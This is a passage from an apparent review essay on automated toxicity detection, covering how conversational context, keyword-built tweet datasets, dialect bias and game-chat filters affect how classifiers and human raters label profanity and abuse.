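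News comments are closer to the Twitter pattern, but they include cases of both kinds. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) showed new raters 10,000 comments with the previous comment included. Earlier raters had judged the same comments without it. The share of raters who found a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of the comments and rose for 9.6%. Some of these changes come only from the different number of raters, because most comments had ten the first time and five the second, and five raters can't produce a share of one in ten. About 95% of the comments kept the same yes-or-no label.

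"Keep the hell out" is an example of a harmless message that sounds hostile when read alone. The previous comment had asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". Context can also make a message seem more toxic. 37% of raters found "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" toxic when they read it alone, and 80% did after reading the comment it mocked, which had called someone predictable.

An even shorter example comes from the Contextual Abuse Dataset of Reddit comments, whose annotators read the whole preceding thread. They labelled the comment "No u" abusive because the exchange had begun with a homophobic insult. A word list that included "No u" would also flag it as a harmless retort. According to *Graphically Speaking* (Nouri, Cointet and Clavel, 2025), the annotators marked context as critical for a third of the abusive comments in the dataset.

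### Whether classifiers gain from the same context

Menini and colleagues also trained classifiers on both sets of labels. BERT reached a macro F1 of 0.893 when trained on single tweets labelled without context, and 0.766 when it was also given the preceding tweet and the labels were made in context. For the abusive class alone, F1 fell from 0.826 to 0.572. The set labelled in context contains fewer abusive tweets, so the researchers cut both sets to the same size and balance. The gap remained, at 0.903 without context against 0.783 for the best context model.

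The two scores differ in their labels as well as their input, so they don't show that context harms classifiers. The first set of labels is easier to predict because profanity predicts so many of them. A fairer test of the input keeps the labels fixed and varies the amount of context. When trained on the in-context labels, BERT scored 0.766 with one earlier tweet and 0.756 with all earlier tweets, which is not a significant difference.

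Other researchers also found little benefit from adding context. Lee, Yoon and Jung (2018), in *Comparative Studies of Detecting Abusive Language on Twitter*, used the original labels of Founta's collection and added the tweet that each message answered or quoted. Their recurrent neural network scored an F1 of 0.804 without the added tweet and 0.801 with it. In *ConvAbuse* (2021), a study of abuse aimed at chatbots, two simple classifiers got worse as the researchers added more turns of the conversation.

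Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested whether Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, did better when given the previous comment. It ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 82% of the time with the previous comment and 79% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. They suspect that comments whose label depends on context were too rare to affect the average. Xenos and colleagues later supported this explanation by finding that the previous comment visibly reduced Perspective's error only on comments for which context had changed the human raters' score by at least 20 percentage points.

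Other studies have found larger gains. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites earlier work in which usernames, article titles and earlier comments improved F1 by 2 to 6 points. Nouri and colleagues represented each Reddit thread as a network of replies and reached an F1 of 0.76, significantly better than models that used the comment alone or joined the earlier comments into one text. Their best model used a median of only five comments. The annotators in this study had also read the thread, so the model could learn how context affected their labels.

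*Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest gain, but it is also the least convincing. BERT's F1 on replies to tweets rose from 0.70 to 0.82 with what the paper calls contextual features. But adding only the text of the tweet being answered left BERT at 0.70 and made three simpler classifiers worse. The improvement came after the researchers also added features such as counts of abusive words and sentiment scores, some of which describe the reply itself. The labels came from the program Perspective, with a manual check, so a model could score well by imitating how that program scores words.

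Large language models can use background that older classifiers could not. In *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025), four models missed the Serbian comment "Why did they elect a sick person?" until the researchers explained that it was about a politician struggling in an interview. Such short descriptions raised recall by 12 percentage points on average, but recall measures how much abuse is caught, not how many false alarms there are. The newest evidence on false alarms is discouraging. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku 5.5 still treated "you" as a sign of toxicity when it was shown the previous comment. The model overstated how much toxicity increased with each further level of replies by 1.29 percentage points per level without that comment, and by 1.59 with it. Human raters who saw the same kind of context called 1.2% of a sample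 of replies toxic, whereas the original raters had called 7.2% toxic.

### Toxicity as a property of an event

All these programs still predict one label for each message, using the conversation as a clue. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) argue in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* that this is the wrong thing to predict. They define toxicity as a property of an event in which an audience interprets a message in a context, perceives it as breaking the relevant norms, and feels stress as a result, so no text is toxic in itself.

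They give each event two scores between 0 and 1, one for the perceived violation of norms (ν) and one for the stress it causes (σ). A function combines the two, and must give 0 if either is absent. The simplest choice is to multiply them:

toxicity for one listener = ν × σ.

Take the insult "You useless bastard" again. A friend who has just won the match might score 0.1 for perceived violation and 0 for stress, so the toxicity is 0. A stranger who has just lost it might score 0.8 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.56. For a group, the framework takes a weighted average of its members' toxicity scores. If the group is the stranger and three bystanders who each score 0.04, equal weights give 0.17. Giving the stranger 70% of the weight and each bystander 10% raises the average to about 0.40. Choosing the weights means deciding whose experience counts, and Berezin and colleagues want operators to state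 that choice openly.

The proposal handles banter well and explains why annotators with different information disagree, but some of its results are odd. A vicious message in Chinese scores low if the recipient cannot read Chinese. The researchers accept this, but add that a low score does not make the message morally defensible. A flirtatious joke can score high even though its author meant it kindly, which conflicts with the definition Pamungkas and colleagues used, because theirs depends on the author's intention to insult. Moderators will usually care about intention when deciding whether to ban someone, but may care more about a message's effect when deciding whether to hide it.

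The definition also risks bringing back the confusion between "no swearing here" and "no attacks on people". If someone praises the cake with the F-word, a guest who hates swearing may perceive a broken norm and be upset. Both scores are then above zero, so the compliment counts as toxic. Berezin and colleagues can reply that an operator must declare which norms are relevant, and could leave swearing off the list. That seems right, but then the declared rule largely decides what counts as toxic, which the definition was supposed to do.

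### What a moderator could measure

To apply the definition literally, a moderator would need to know who read the message, which norms those readers apply, how they understood it and how much stress it caused them. Berezin and colleagues discuss several ways to measure stress. Cortisol is an accurate measure but requires bodily samples. Heart rate and skin response are easier to record, sometimes with a smartwatch. Replies are the easiest to collect, and may show stress through a change of tone, escalation or withdrawal.

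None of this is available when a filter has to decide whether to let a message through, because nobody has read it yet. The filter can only predict the reaction. Measurements taken afterwards come too late to prevent harm and are hard to interpret. A player's pulse may be racing because of the game, and someone who stops typing may be hurt or just busy. Collecting such data from every user would also be intrusive, and the researchers warn against using the framework to justify surveillance. When evidence is missing, they want a system to report uncertainty or pass the case to a person.

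A moderator can, however, use rough substitutes in real time. The preceding messages are often available, and some classifiers for game chat already take them as input. AutoMod, the filter on the streaming site Twitch, lacks conversational context. Speed limits the use of context but does not rule it out. Nouri and colleagues report that their thread model takes 100 to 200 milliseconds per decision, compared with several seconds for the large generative models of the time.

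Xenos and colleagues trained a version of BERT to predict, from a comment alone, whether context would change people's judgment of it. Context changed people's judgment of 40% of the 250 comments the model ranked as most likely to be affected, compared with 17% of 250 random comments. A platform could use such a model to decide which flagged messages a moderator should read together with the message before them, so that moderators don't have to read every thread.

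## Tweet collections built from word lists, and the classifiers trained on them

Classifiers learn from messages that people have collected and labelled, but abusive tweets are rare. Founta and colleagues estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse, so a researcher who labelled 10,000 random tweets would find between 10 and 300 abusive ones. To find more, many researchers search for tweets that contain words from a list. Classifiers trained on these tweets then repeat some of the list's mistakes.

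### Searching Twitter with Hatebase

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, started from Hatebase, an online list of words and phrases that internet users have identified as hate speech. They searched Twitter for these terms and downloaded 85.4 million tweets from the timelines of the 33,458 users whose tweets contained them. They then randomly sampled about 25,000 of the tweets that contained a Hatebase term. At least three crowd workers labelled each one as hate speech, as offensive but not hate speech, or as neither.

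The researchers defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to demean, humiliate or insult its members. They asked the workers to consider the context and told them that no single word, however offensive, was enough to make a tweet hate speech.

Only 5% of the tweets got a majority vote for hate speech from the workers, and only 1.3% got a unanimous one. Majorities called 76% offensive and 16.6% neither. Some tweets in the last group were collected because Hatebase lists "charlie" and "bird", which people seldom use hatefully.

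Because the definition of hate speech covers attacks on groups, a crude insult to one person usually counts as merely offensive and falls outside the 5%. Some of the hate speech labels also look wrong. Workers gave one to a tweet about realising "how curiosity is a bitch", and Davidson and colleagues suspect that the workers mistook curiosity for a person. Even so, the list was plainly poor at detecting hate speech. Davidson and colleagues recommend that anyone who must use a list choose a shorter one with higher precision, and they published a cut-down version of Hatebase to serve as one.

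### The same rule on three collections

In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) counted how often words from a list appear in this collection, known as Davidson, and in two others, Founta and AbuseEval. The list combined 1,532 slurs from Hatebase with 298 profanities from noswearing.com. Menini and colleagues took their threads from Founta. For AbuseEval, experts relabelled the tweets in OLID as abusive or not.

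To compare the collections, Yin and Zubiaga sorted every tweet into abuse, offensive language that is not abuse, and normal language. In the Davidson and Founta collections, the abuse category contains the tweets labelled as hate speech. The resulting counts can be used to test the rule that any tweet containing a listed word is abusive.

| Collection | Tweets | With a listed word | Abusive, with a listed word | All abusive | Precision | Recall |
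|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 14,100 | 2,054 | 764 | 2,927 | 37% | 26% |
| Davidson | 24,783 | 24,563 | 1,408 | 1,430 | 6% | 98% |
| Founta | 99,996 | 31,945 | 2,673 | 4,965 | 8% | 54% |

The 98% recall in Davidson results from how the tweets were collected. Davidson took only tweets with a Hatebase term, so hate speech without one had almost no chance of getting in. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, the list caught 20 of the 30 attacks. A dataset of only the 100 messages it flagged would contain just those 20 attacks, all with a listed word, so the list's measured recall would be 100%.

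Even in Davidson, 220 tweets contain no word on Yin and Zubiaga's list, presumably because the two teams used slightly different versions of Hatebase or matched words differently. Of these tweets, 22 (10%) are abusive, compared with 5.7% of the tweets that contain a listed word. The numbers are small, but within this collection a match is not evidence of abuse.

The other collections give a fairer idea of recall. Founta and colleagues combined a large random sample with tweets that had both a listed word and negative sentiment. OLID comes mostly from searches for phrases that are not offensive in themselves, such as "you are" and "gun control". Of the three recall figures, AbuseEval's 26% is therefore the least affected by word lists, although a search for "you are" still over-represents tweets addressed to somebody.

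Founta's 8% precision depends heavily on how "abusive" tweets are counted. Annotators could label a tweet "hateful" or "abusive", and Yin and Zubiaga moved the "abusive" tweets to the offensive category because the collection's definition of "abusive" doesn't mention intention and the annotators could not tell "abusive" from "offensive". If those tweets counted as abuse, the same list would have 83% precision on the same tweets, but the rule being applied would be closer to a ban on swearing than a ban on attacking people.

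### How the word becomes a shortcut

A trained classifier processes the whole message, so it could in principle learn not to flag friendly swearing. That requires correctly labeled examples, and Founta has few. The tweets its makers added because they contained listed words also had to have negative sentiment, so a cheer with a swear word in it could enter the dataset only through the random sample or because a program misclassified its sentiment. As a result, 8% of the normal tweets in Founta contain a listed word, compared with 82% of the hateful and abusive ones.

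The labelling strengthens the link between profanity and toxicity. Crowd workers judged each tweet without its conversation and with only brief definitions. Nearly half of them were in Venezuela, and Founta and colleagues did not consider whether this affected the results. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) found a correlation of 0.67 between whether a tweet contained a swear word and whether it was labelled hateful or abusive. Some of this correlation is real, because people do swear when they attack someone. But when Menini and colleagues had tweets from this collection labelled again, the correlation with profanity was about half as strong if the workers could read the thread.

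Better instructions seem to help. Yin and Zubiaga report a chi-squared statistic (χ²) for each collection, which measures how far the labels depend on listed words but also grows with the number of tweets. Dividing by that number, n, gives a fairer comparison:

V = √(χ² / n).

Cramér's V measures the association between the listed words and the labels, from 0 for none to 1 for the strongest possible. It is 0.76 for Founta, 0.36 for AbuseEval and 0.16 for Davidson, whose workers were told not to judge by the word alone. Davidson's figure is also low because nearly every tweet in the dataset contains a listed word, so the presence of one does little to distinguish the labels.

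Training adjusts a model until its predictions match as many labels as possible. If "hateful" and "abusive" both count as toxic, a model could match 89% of Founta's labels by flagging every tweet that contains a listed word and no others. Learning to recognize harmless uses of those words could add at most 5.5 percentage points, because only 5,517 of the 99,996 tweets are labeled normal and contain a listed word. Harmless uses are also much harder to learn than a list of a few hundred words. When a tweet contains a listed word and the rest of it is ambiguous, the model does best by flagging it, since 83% of all tweets with a listed word are labeled toxic.

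### Harmless posts with listed words

Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on Founta, and its predictions matched 94.2% of the labels in the test set. But it also flagged 64.7% of the non-toxic tweets that contained a swear word. A word list would have flagged all of them, so RoBERTa avoided only about a third of the list's false positives on these tweets.

Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT on each of their three collections. It often mislabelled normal posts containing listed words as offensive, and less often as abusive. These errors were most common in Founta, where labels depend most on listed words, and rarest in Davidson, where BERT recognised normal posts about equally well with or without a listed word.

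Yin and Zubiaga conclude that collecting tweets by keyword can help a classifier, as long as the annotators don't also label by keyword. The collection then contains many harmless uses to learn from. This is plausible, but Davidson is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Most of its casual swearing is labelled "offensive", and few of its normal tweets contain profanity. Many of those normal tweets matched the keyword list because of words with another meaning, such as "bird". BERT may therefore have learned mainly that "bird" usually refers to the animal, which doesn't help it recognise friendly swearing.

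The original classifier of Davidson and colleagues misclassified a tweet that praised an actor. The writer, who described himself as gay, began with "He's a damn good actor" and celebrated an openly queer actor's leading role. Only 44% of the tweets the classifier flagged as hate speech were hate speech, and it found 61% of the hate speech in the collection.

A classifier also learns patterns specific to the collection it is trained on. BERT had a macro F1 of 0.752 on Davidson when it was trained on Davidson, but only 0.466 when it was trained on AbuseEval. The two collections differ in their definitions of abuse and in how words relate to labels, so a good score on one collection is little evidence of how well a classifier will perform in a real chat room.

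### Eighteen harmless sentences

Perspective, which the previous section tested with and without context, brought this kind of classifier into wide use outside research. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. It gave each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and publishers such as the New York Times used it to moderate comments. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026).

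For *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) wrote SASS, a set of 250 sentences meant to expose weaknesses in Perspective. Most are harmful sentences without rude words, such as politely phrased threats. One group contains harmless sentences that they expected Perspective to flag, and 18 of these include a swear word. They give "Holy fuck I got the job!" as an example. Perspective scored all 18 above 0.5, which the researchers counted as toxic. In the same group, "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave" scored 0.67, although people use "freaking" to avoid swearing.

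They ran the same test on GPT-3, a general language model that OpenAI released in 2020. With a few solved examples in the prompt (a few-shot prompt), it labeled 15 of the 18 sentences toxic, or 83%. It labeled 6 toxic with no solved examples and 4 with one.

The few-shot prompt contained two solved examples, a sexist claim marked toxic and a remark about grilling with the neighbours marked harmless. Neither includes a swear word, so they didn't show the model how to label swearing, but they did make it more likely to label any sentence toxic. It caught 52% of the harmful sentences, up from 19% without examples, but it also flagged 28% of the neutral ones, up from none. The 83% therefore reflects the prompt as much as it reflects GPT-3.

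Piedras and colleagues checked more than half of their sentences against Perspective while writing them and set the human toxicity scores themselves, so Perspective's 18 out of 18 is not an estimate of its error rate on ordinary comments either. But an earlier experiment by Gröndahl and colleagues (2018) had a similar result. Adding the f-word to "You are great" raised the score from 0.03 to 0.82.

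Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will close after December 31, 2026, so nobody will be able to repeat the SASS test on it after that. Its scores were never stable, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which other researchers rescored a set of prompts with a later version, which labelled about half as many of them toxic.

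The fault will remain after the service ends. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw published, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

Newer models' results vary a good deal. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five systems on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences for hate speech detectors. The test used harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as "That's a great fucking idea", and hateful ones without slurs or profanity. The table gives the results for English. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are language models released in 2025 that screen messages for safety.

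| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Hate without rude words missed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

The larger Qwen3Guard produced about half as many false positives as the word list and missed far less. PolyGuard missed almost nothing but flagged more harmless sentences than the list did. Developers built both models to classify requests to a chatbot, so this was not their usual task. Sabadin and colleagues work for or advise a company that sells moderation tools, though they didn't test its products.

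The harmless sentences behind these percentages include mentions of minority groups, quoted hate speech and reclaimed slurs as well as profanity, so the percentages are not error rates for swearing alone. On harmless profanity, the four models that HateCheck tested in 2021 were almost perfect. This doesn't contradict SASS, because HateCheck tests whether models can tell if a sentence expresses hatred of a group. A system can recognise that "a great fucking idea" isn't hate speech and still score it as rude, and therefore toxic.

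### Twice as many flags for one dialect

Word lists and the classifiers trained on their results affect some speakers more than others. In African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans, "his ass" can mean "him". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) entered two versions of a sentence into Perspective. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6% for toxicity, and "I saw his ass yesterday" scored 95%.

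Sap and colleagues then trained classifiers on Davidson and Founta. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a program that had learned which words are typical of neighbourhoods with different populations. The table shows how often the classifiers wrongly gave a tweet the label in the second column.

| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
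| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The true gap may be wider, because annotators who misread the dialect had probably already labelled some harmless tweets offensive. The Founta classifier also mislabelled 30.5% of the hateful, abusive or spam tweets in white-aligned English as normal, compared with 4.2% of those in African American English.

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found similar disparities with a simpler classifier, trained separately on five collections. They applied it to tweets by users whose language was mostly typical of either Black or white Americans. When trained on the 2017 Davidson collection, the classifier labeled 17.3% of the first group's tweets and 6.5% of the second's as offensive. When trained on Founta, it labeled 17.8% and 8.0% as abusive.

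Nobody had labelled these tweets for abuse, so the two groups might really have differed in how often they were abusive. To reduce this problem, the researchers also compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps shrank, which suggests that word frequencies explain much of the disparity. "Bitch", for instance, appeared in 1.7% of the first group's tweets and 0.5% of the second's, so a list that includes it would flag the first group more than three times as often for that word alone. But among tweets with "bitch", the Founta classifier still labelled 7.4% of the first group's as hate speech and only 2.7% of the second's, apparently because it had also learned to treat other features of the dialect as signs of hate.

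Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, looked for the kinds of tweet responsible. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each text belongs to each group. They ran one with 30 topics on 75,023 tweets from Founta and found two topics strongly associated with abusive labels.

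One of these topics mixed angry outbursts, personal attacks and pornography, and was less common in abusive tweets that looked like African American English. The other, named "cursing", was closely tied to the dialect. Its predicted share was more than half in a tweet with an 80% chance of being in African American English. In one typical example, someone hates "ole dusty ass mississippi" but says that certain moments make it necessary to be there. Davidson and Bhattacharya doubt that such tweets are meant as abuse, although they also found a racist imitation of the dialect. The program that estimates dialect may rely on some of the same swear words as the annotators, which would exaggerate the association.

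### Repairing the model or the labels

Giving annotators more information is one way to reduce the bias. Sap and colleagues had crowd workers judge 1,351 tweets and told some of them which dialect a tweet was probably in. The share of African American English tweets that the workers said could offend someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1%, and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the drop doesn't prove that the new labels were more accurate.

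Other researchers have kept the existing labels and changed how the classifier is trained. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to detect toxic tweets while discouraging it from relying on signs of dialect. They report far fewer false positives on African American English and little loss in detecting hate speech.

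Zhou and colleagues were less successful with swear words. In one method, they trained two models together and gave the first only the number of swear words in each tweet. The second could gain little by learning what the first already predicted, so it had to rely on the rest of the tweet. The second model wrongly flagged far fewer tweets for their swear words, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. It also flagged 14.0% of harmless mentions of minority groups, up from 10.2%.

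Another method was to train RoBERTa only on the third of the tweets that were hardest or most ambiguous for a model, where the word is a less reliable clue. Accuracy held up, but RoBERTa improved little on harmless swearing.

The lost accuracy is hard to interpret because the same annotators labeled the training and test data, so both sets of labels may have the same bias. Removing that bias from a model can therefore lower its score without making it worse at detecting toxicity, and researchers who pick the highest-scoring model may pick the more biased one.

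Zhou and colleagues had more success when they changed the labels. They used GPT-3 to translate tweets from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier rated the translation harmless, they relabeled the original tweet as non-toxic. A model trained on the new labels showed less dialect bias than the models they had tried to correct during training. They call this only a proof of concept, since it depends on automatic translations and on a classifier that may itself be biased. It also helps only when the translation drops the offending word, so it does little for a friendly "fuck yeah", which is much the same in both dialects.

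### Finding rude language and finding abuse

Word lists do much better at finding rude language. Yin and Zubiaga cite earlier work in which a detector based purely on a word list was competitive at finding offensive language, and their own counts show why. In the Founta dataset, labelling every tweet that contains a listed word as offensive or abusive gives a precision of 83% and a recall of 82%.

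A more direct comparison uses only the tweets that Founta's annotators called "abusive", for which the list has an F1 of 80%. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained for their 2019 study reached 88% on a slightly smaller version of the collection. The classifier is clearly better, but the list needed no training data, and an operator can read it in an afternoon.

In AbuseEval, the list identifies offensive or abusive language with 72% precision but only 32% recall. In Davidson, its precision is 84%, but flagging every tweet would be almost as precise, because 83% of the collection is offensive or abusive. The list's success therefore depends partly on which tweets the researchers collected and how they defined offensive language. OLID's definition, for example, includes even a friendly swear word.

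Abuse also contains listed words less often than other offensive language does. In AbuseEval, 74% of abusive tweets contain no listed words, compared with 59% of tweets that are offensive but not abusive. In Founta, the figures are 46% and 13%. Yin and Zubiaga found that BERT, a trained classifier, was more likely to miss abuse without listed words than to flag harmless posts that contained them.

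Adding words to the list doesn't solve the problem. Sabadin and colleagues had removed very common words such as "people" from their list. After they restored those words, the list missed 46% of the hateful HateCheck sentences, down from 61%, but flagged 70% of the harmless ones, up from 53%. Words such as "gay" and "black" appeared in much of the hate the list caught, but they also caused many of its false positives.

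## Players swearing in game chat

In World of Tanks, an online team game, "kill that Tiger" is an order to shoot at a German tank. A word list that contains "kill" flags both this order and "kill yourself". Players also swear at bad luck and their own mistakes, and some taunt opponents as part of the fun. Researchers have built game chat filters that use earlier lines from the match, who is speaking or the target of a swear word. These filters seem to catch far more toxic chat than keyword filters, but they still don't reliably distinguish harmless lines from insults.

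### Short lines and violent words

Players type while they are playing, so their messages are short. *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany, 2023) reports an average of 2.4 words per line in a collection of chat from Dota 2, a battle game for two teams of five, 3.2 in the shooter Rainbow Six Siege and 4.0 in the sword-fighting game For Honor. The news comments used for comparison average 55 words. Many game messages are also stock phrases. "Gg", for "good game", makes up 2,703 of the 42,959 World of Tanks messages used to train a filter in *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues, 2026).

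General-purpose word lists fit this vocabulary badly. In *GameTox*, Naseem, Shiwakoti and colleagues (2025) published about 53,000 World of Tanks messages and automatically labelled every word. Their list of toxic terms had 21,094 entries. The terms it matched most often in messages that people had judged non-toxic included "kills" and "nie" (Polish for "not"). The list also contained "battle", though the game consists of tank battles.

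Real profanity is often harmless too. *Toxicity Detection in Multiplayer Online Games* (Märtens, Shen and colleagues, 2015) studies Defense of the Ancients (DotA), the predecessor of Dota 2. It cites a player who admits a mistake with "sry, I am such a noob - lol", using a common insult for an unskilled player. Others swear at the situation, as in "f* this".

Trash talk, the taunting of opponents, is harder to classify. Kwak and Blackburn (2014), in *Linguistic Analysis of Toxic Behavior in an Online Video Game*, call it an important part of immersion in a competitive game and want any warning system to allow for it. Yang and colleagues, who worked with the publisher Ubisoft, adapted their categories from the Fair Play Alliance, an association of game companies. One category covers insults or attacks on another player or team, and another covers any other offensive message that harms a player's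 reasonable enjoyment of the game. Neither definition exempts trash talk or mentions swearing. An annotator who applied them literally would probably flag "your aim is terrible" but not "fuck, missed again", the reverse of what a word list does.

Players can also adapt to a filter. Blackburn and Kwak (2014) point out in *STFU NOOB!* that a toxic player could replace "noob" with a sarcastic "Wow, you are a great player!"

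### Early studies of League of Legends and DotA

League of Legends, another battle game for teams of five, once had a Tribunal in which players reviewed cases of alleged toxic behaviour and voted on whether the accused were guilty. Kwak and Blackburn collected 590,311 North American cases, covering 2.1 million matches. They compared the messages of accused players with those of the opposing team in matches where no opponent had reported the accused.

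Kwak and Blackburn listed the 1,000 most common words for each group, after removing words such as "the". The two lists shared 867 words, including "fucking". They conclude that a simple dictionary would have trouble filtering bad words. Only the accused players' list included the misspellings "fuckign" and "fukin" and the word "uninstall", which isn't rude but can be used to tell a teammate to give up the game. Pairs of words were more informative than "fucking" alone. "Fucking useless" and "report noob" were common only among the accused.

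The overlap doesn't show that the two groups swore equally often, because a word in tenth place on one list and 900th on the other would count as shared. Some of the accused had also not been found guilty. Even so, the overlap makes "fucking" by itself a poor reason to suspect anyone.

Märtens and colleagues tried to separate profanity from toxicity in the chat of 12,923 DotA matches from February 2012. They defined toxicity as profane language that a player uses to insult or humiliate a teammate. This definition makes profanity necessary for toxicity but not sufficient.

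To find toxic remarks, they collected every phrase of one to four words that contained a bad word, then labeled the 100 most frequent phrases of each length by hand. A single word counted as toxic if it could be an insult, so "moron" did and "crap" did not. A longer phrase counted if it contained an insult directed at a person, which included "shut the f*" but not "dont give a f*". Of the 400 phrases, 134 were toxic, including 45 of the 100 single words.

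Players used bad words at a fairly steady rate throughout a match, but winning teams used the toxic phrases less near the end, when their victory was apparent. Dying also seemed to provoke toxicity. In 15% of toxic remarks, the writer's character had died in the previous ten seconds, compared with 6% of randomly chosen lines. The different timing suggests that the phrases identify something other than ordinary swearing.

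They are still a word list, though. "Noob" is presumably one of the 45 single words. If so, the method flags "sry, I am such a noob - lol", the message Märtens and colleagues use to show that words alone are not enough.

### ToxBuster and a keyword filter

Yang and colleagues compared Cleanspeak, a commercial filter that searches messages for keywords and patterns, with ToxBuster, a version of BERT trained on game chat. ToxBuster labels each word of a line and also takes the earlier chat as input.

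The researchers hired people who had recently played Rainbow Six Siege or For Honor to label about 195,000 lines. Three annotators labelled each line and could read all the earlier chat. The annotators marked 32% of the Rainbow Six Siege lines and 21% of the For Honor lines as toxic. These shares are probably higher than in ordinary play, because the researchers favoured matches with a lot of chat or with players others had reported.

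| System | Rainbow Six Siege: precision | Rainbow Six Siege: recall | For Honor: precision | For Honor: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanspeak | 67% | 29% | 66% | 39% |
| Perspective | 75% | 24% | 73% | 38% |
| Detoxify | 63% | 30% | 66% | 50% |
| ToxBuster (estimate) | 81% | 74% | 78% | 72% |

In the last row, the 83% precision and 84% recall that Yang and colleagues report for ToxBuster on Rainbow Six Siege are averages over nine classes, weighted by size, and the largest class is "non-toxic". By that measure, a filter that never flagged anything would have a recall of 68%, so the 84% is not comparable with Cleanspeak's 29%. An earlier version of the paper, *ToxBuster* (Yang, Maricar and colleagues, 2023), presents the same averages as results for sorting lines into toxic and non-toxic, which the later version contradicts.

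The estimates in the table come from ToxBuster's scores for the non-toxic class and the share of toxic lines. On Rainbow Six Siege, for instance, 88% of the text it labelled non-toxic was non-toxic, and it correctly labelled 92% of the non-toxic text. The estimates are rough because ToxBuster labels words, while the other systems label lines. ToxBuster still performs much better than the other systems, although it had the advantage of training on chat from the same games.

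About one in three of Cleanspeak's flags was wrong, and that share would be higher in matches with less toxic chat. Its scores imply that it flagged about 7% of the non-toxic lines in Rainbow Six Siege. If only 10% of lines were toxic and the filter still flagged the same shares of toxic and non-toxic lines, its precision (the share of flags that are correct) would fall from 67% to 32%.

Cleanspeak's recall in Rainbow Six Siege is only 29% partly because spam counts as toxic. More than a third of the game's toxic lines are spam, which includes random letters and repeated messages. A keyword filter has little chance of catching these, and an operator who only wanted to stop attacks on people might not mind missing them. In For Honor, where about a tenth of the toxic lines are spam, Cleanspeak's recall was 10 points higher.

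In Dota 2 chat, Cleanspeak found 3% of the toxic lines and Perspective found 1%. Yang and colleagues blame slang and short messages. Those can't easily explain why only 11% of the lines Perspective flagged were toxic, when 24% of all lines were. A filter that flagged lines at random would have done better, so there may be a problem with the data or the labels.

### The price of few false alarms

Companies that punish players automatically want very few false alarms, so Yang and colleagues also tested ToxBuster with a threshold high enough that 90% of its flags were correct. At that threshold, it caught 67% of the spam in Rainbow Six Siege, but only 14% of the hate and harassment and 1.2% of the insults. It worked mainly as a spam filter, because spam is repetitive and insults often use the same words as harmless lines.

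With the same threshold, ToxBuster flagged 82% of the players whom others had reported for their chat during one week. But it flagged 29% of all players, and only about 15% of those had a chat report against them. The rest were not necessarily harmless, because many toxic players go unreported. Still, catching most of the reported players is weak evidence of accuracy when the filter flags so many people.

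The researchers also read 100 of ToxBuster's false positives and 100 of its false negatives. Only 25 of the false positives were clearly harmless, while 42 contained sexual remarks unrelated to the game and 33 mentioned racial groups or used racial terms. Of the false negatives, 65 contained misspellings. In five others counted as false negatives, the annotators had marked profanity as toxic although the player had not used it in a toxic way, so ToxBuster was correct not to flag them.

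### Earlier lines, speakers and other games

Earlier chat helped ToxBuster more than earlier messages had helped most classifiers for tweets and Wikipedia comments. On Rainbow Six Siege chat, its weighted F1 was 77.4 with only the current line, 78.9 with the same player's earlier lines added, and 81.7 with all the earlier chat the player could have read. It rose to 83.3 when the researchers also added each line's writer, team and audience. The writer's identity was the most useful of these three additions.

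The larger gain is probably due partly to the labels, because the players who labelled these lines had read the conversation, as had the Reddit annotators in Nouri and colleagues' work. The meaning of a three-word line also depends more on context than that of a news comment does.

Some of the gain may come from detecting spam rather than tone. Many messages count as spam because they are repeated, and a model can't detect repetition without the earlier lines. But in For Honor, where only 2% of lines are spam, the history and speaker information together raised F1 from 81.9 to 85.1. They made almost no difference on Dota 2. That dataset contains only messages sent to both teams, and its annotators labelled merged lines.

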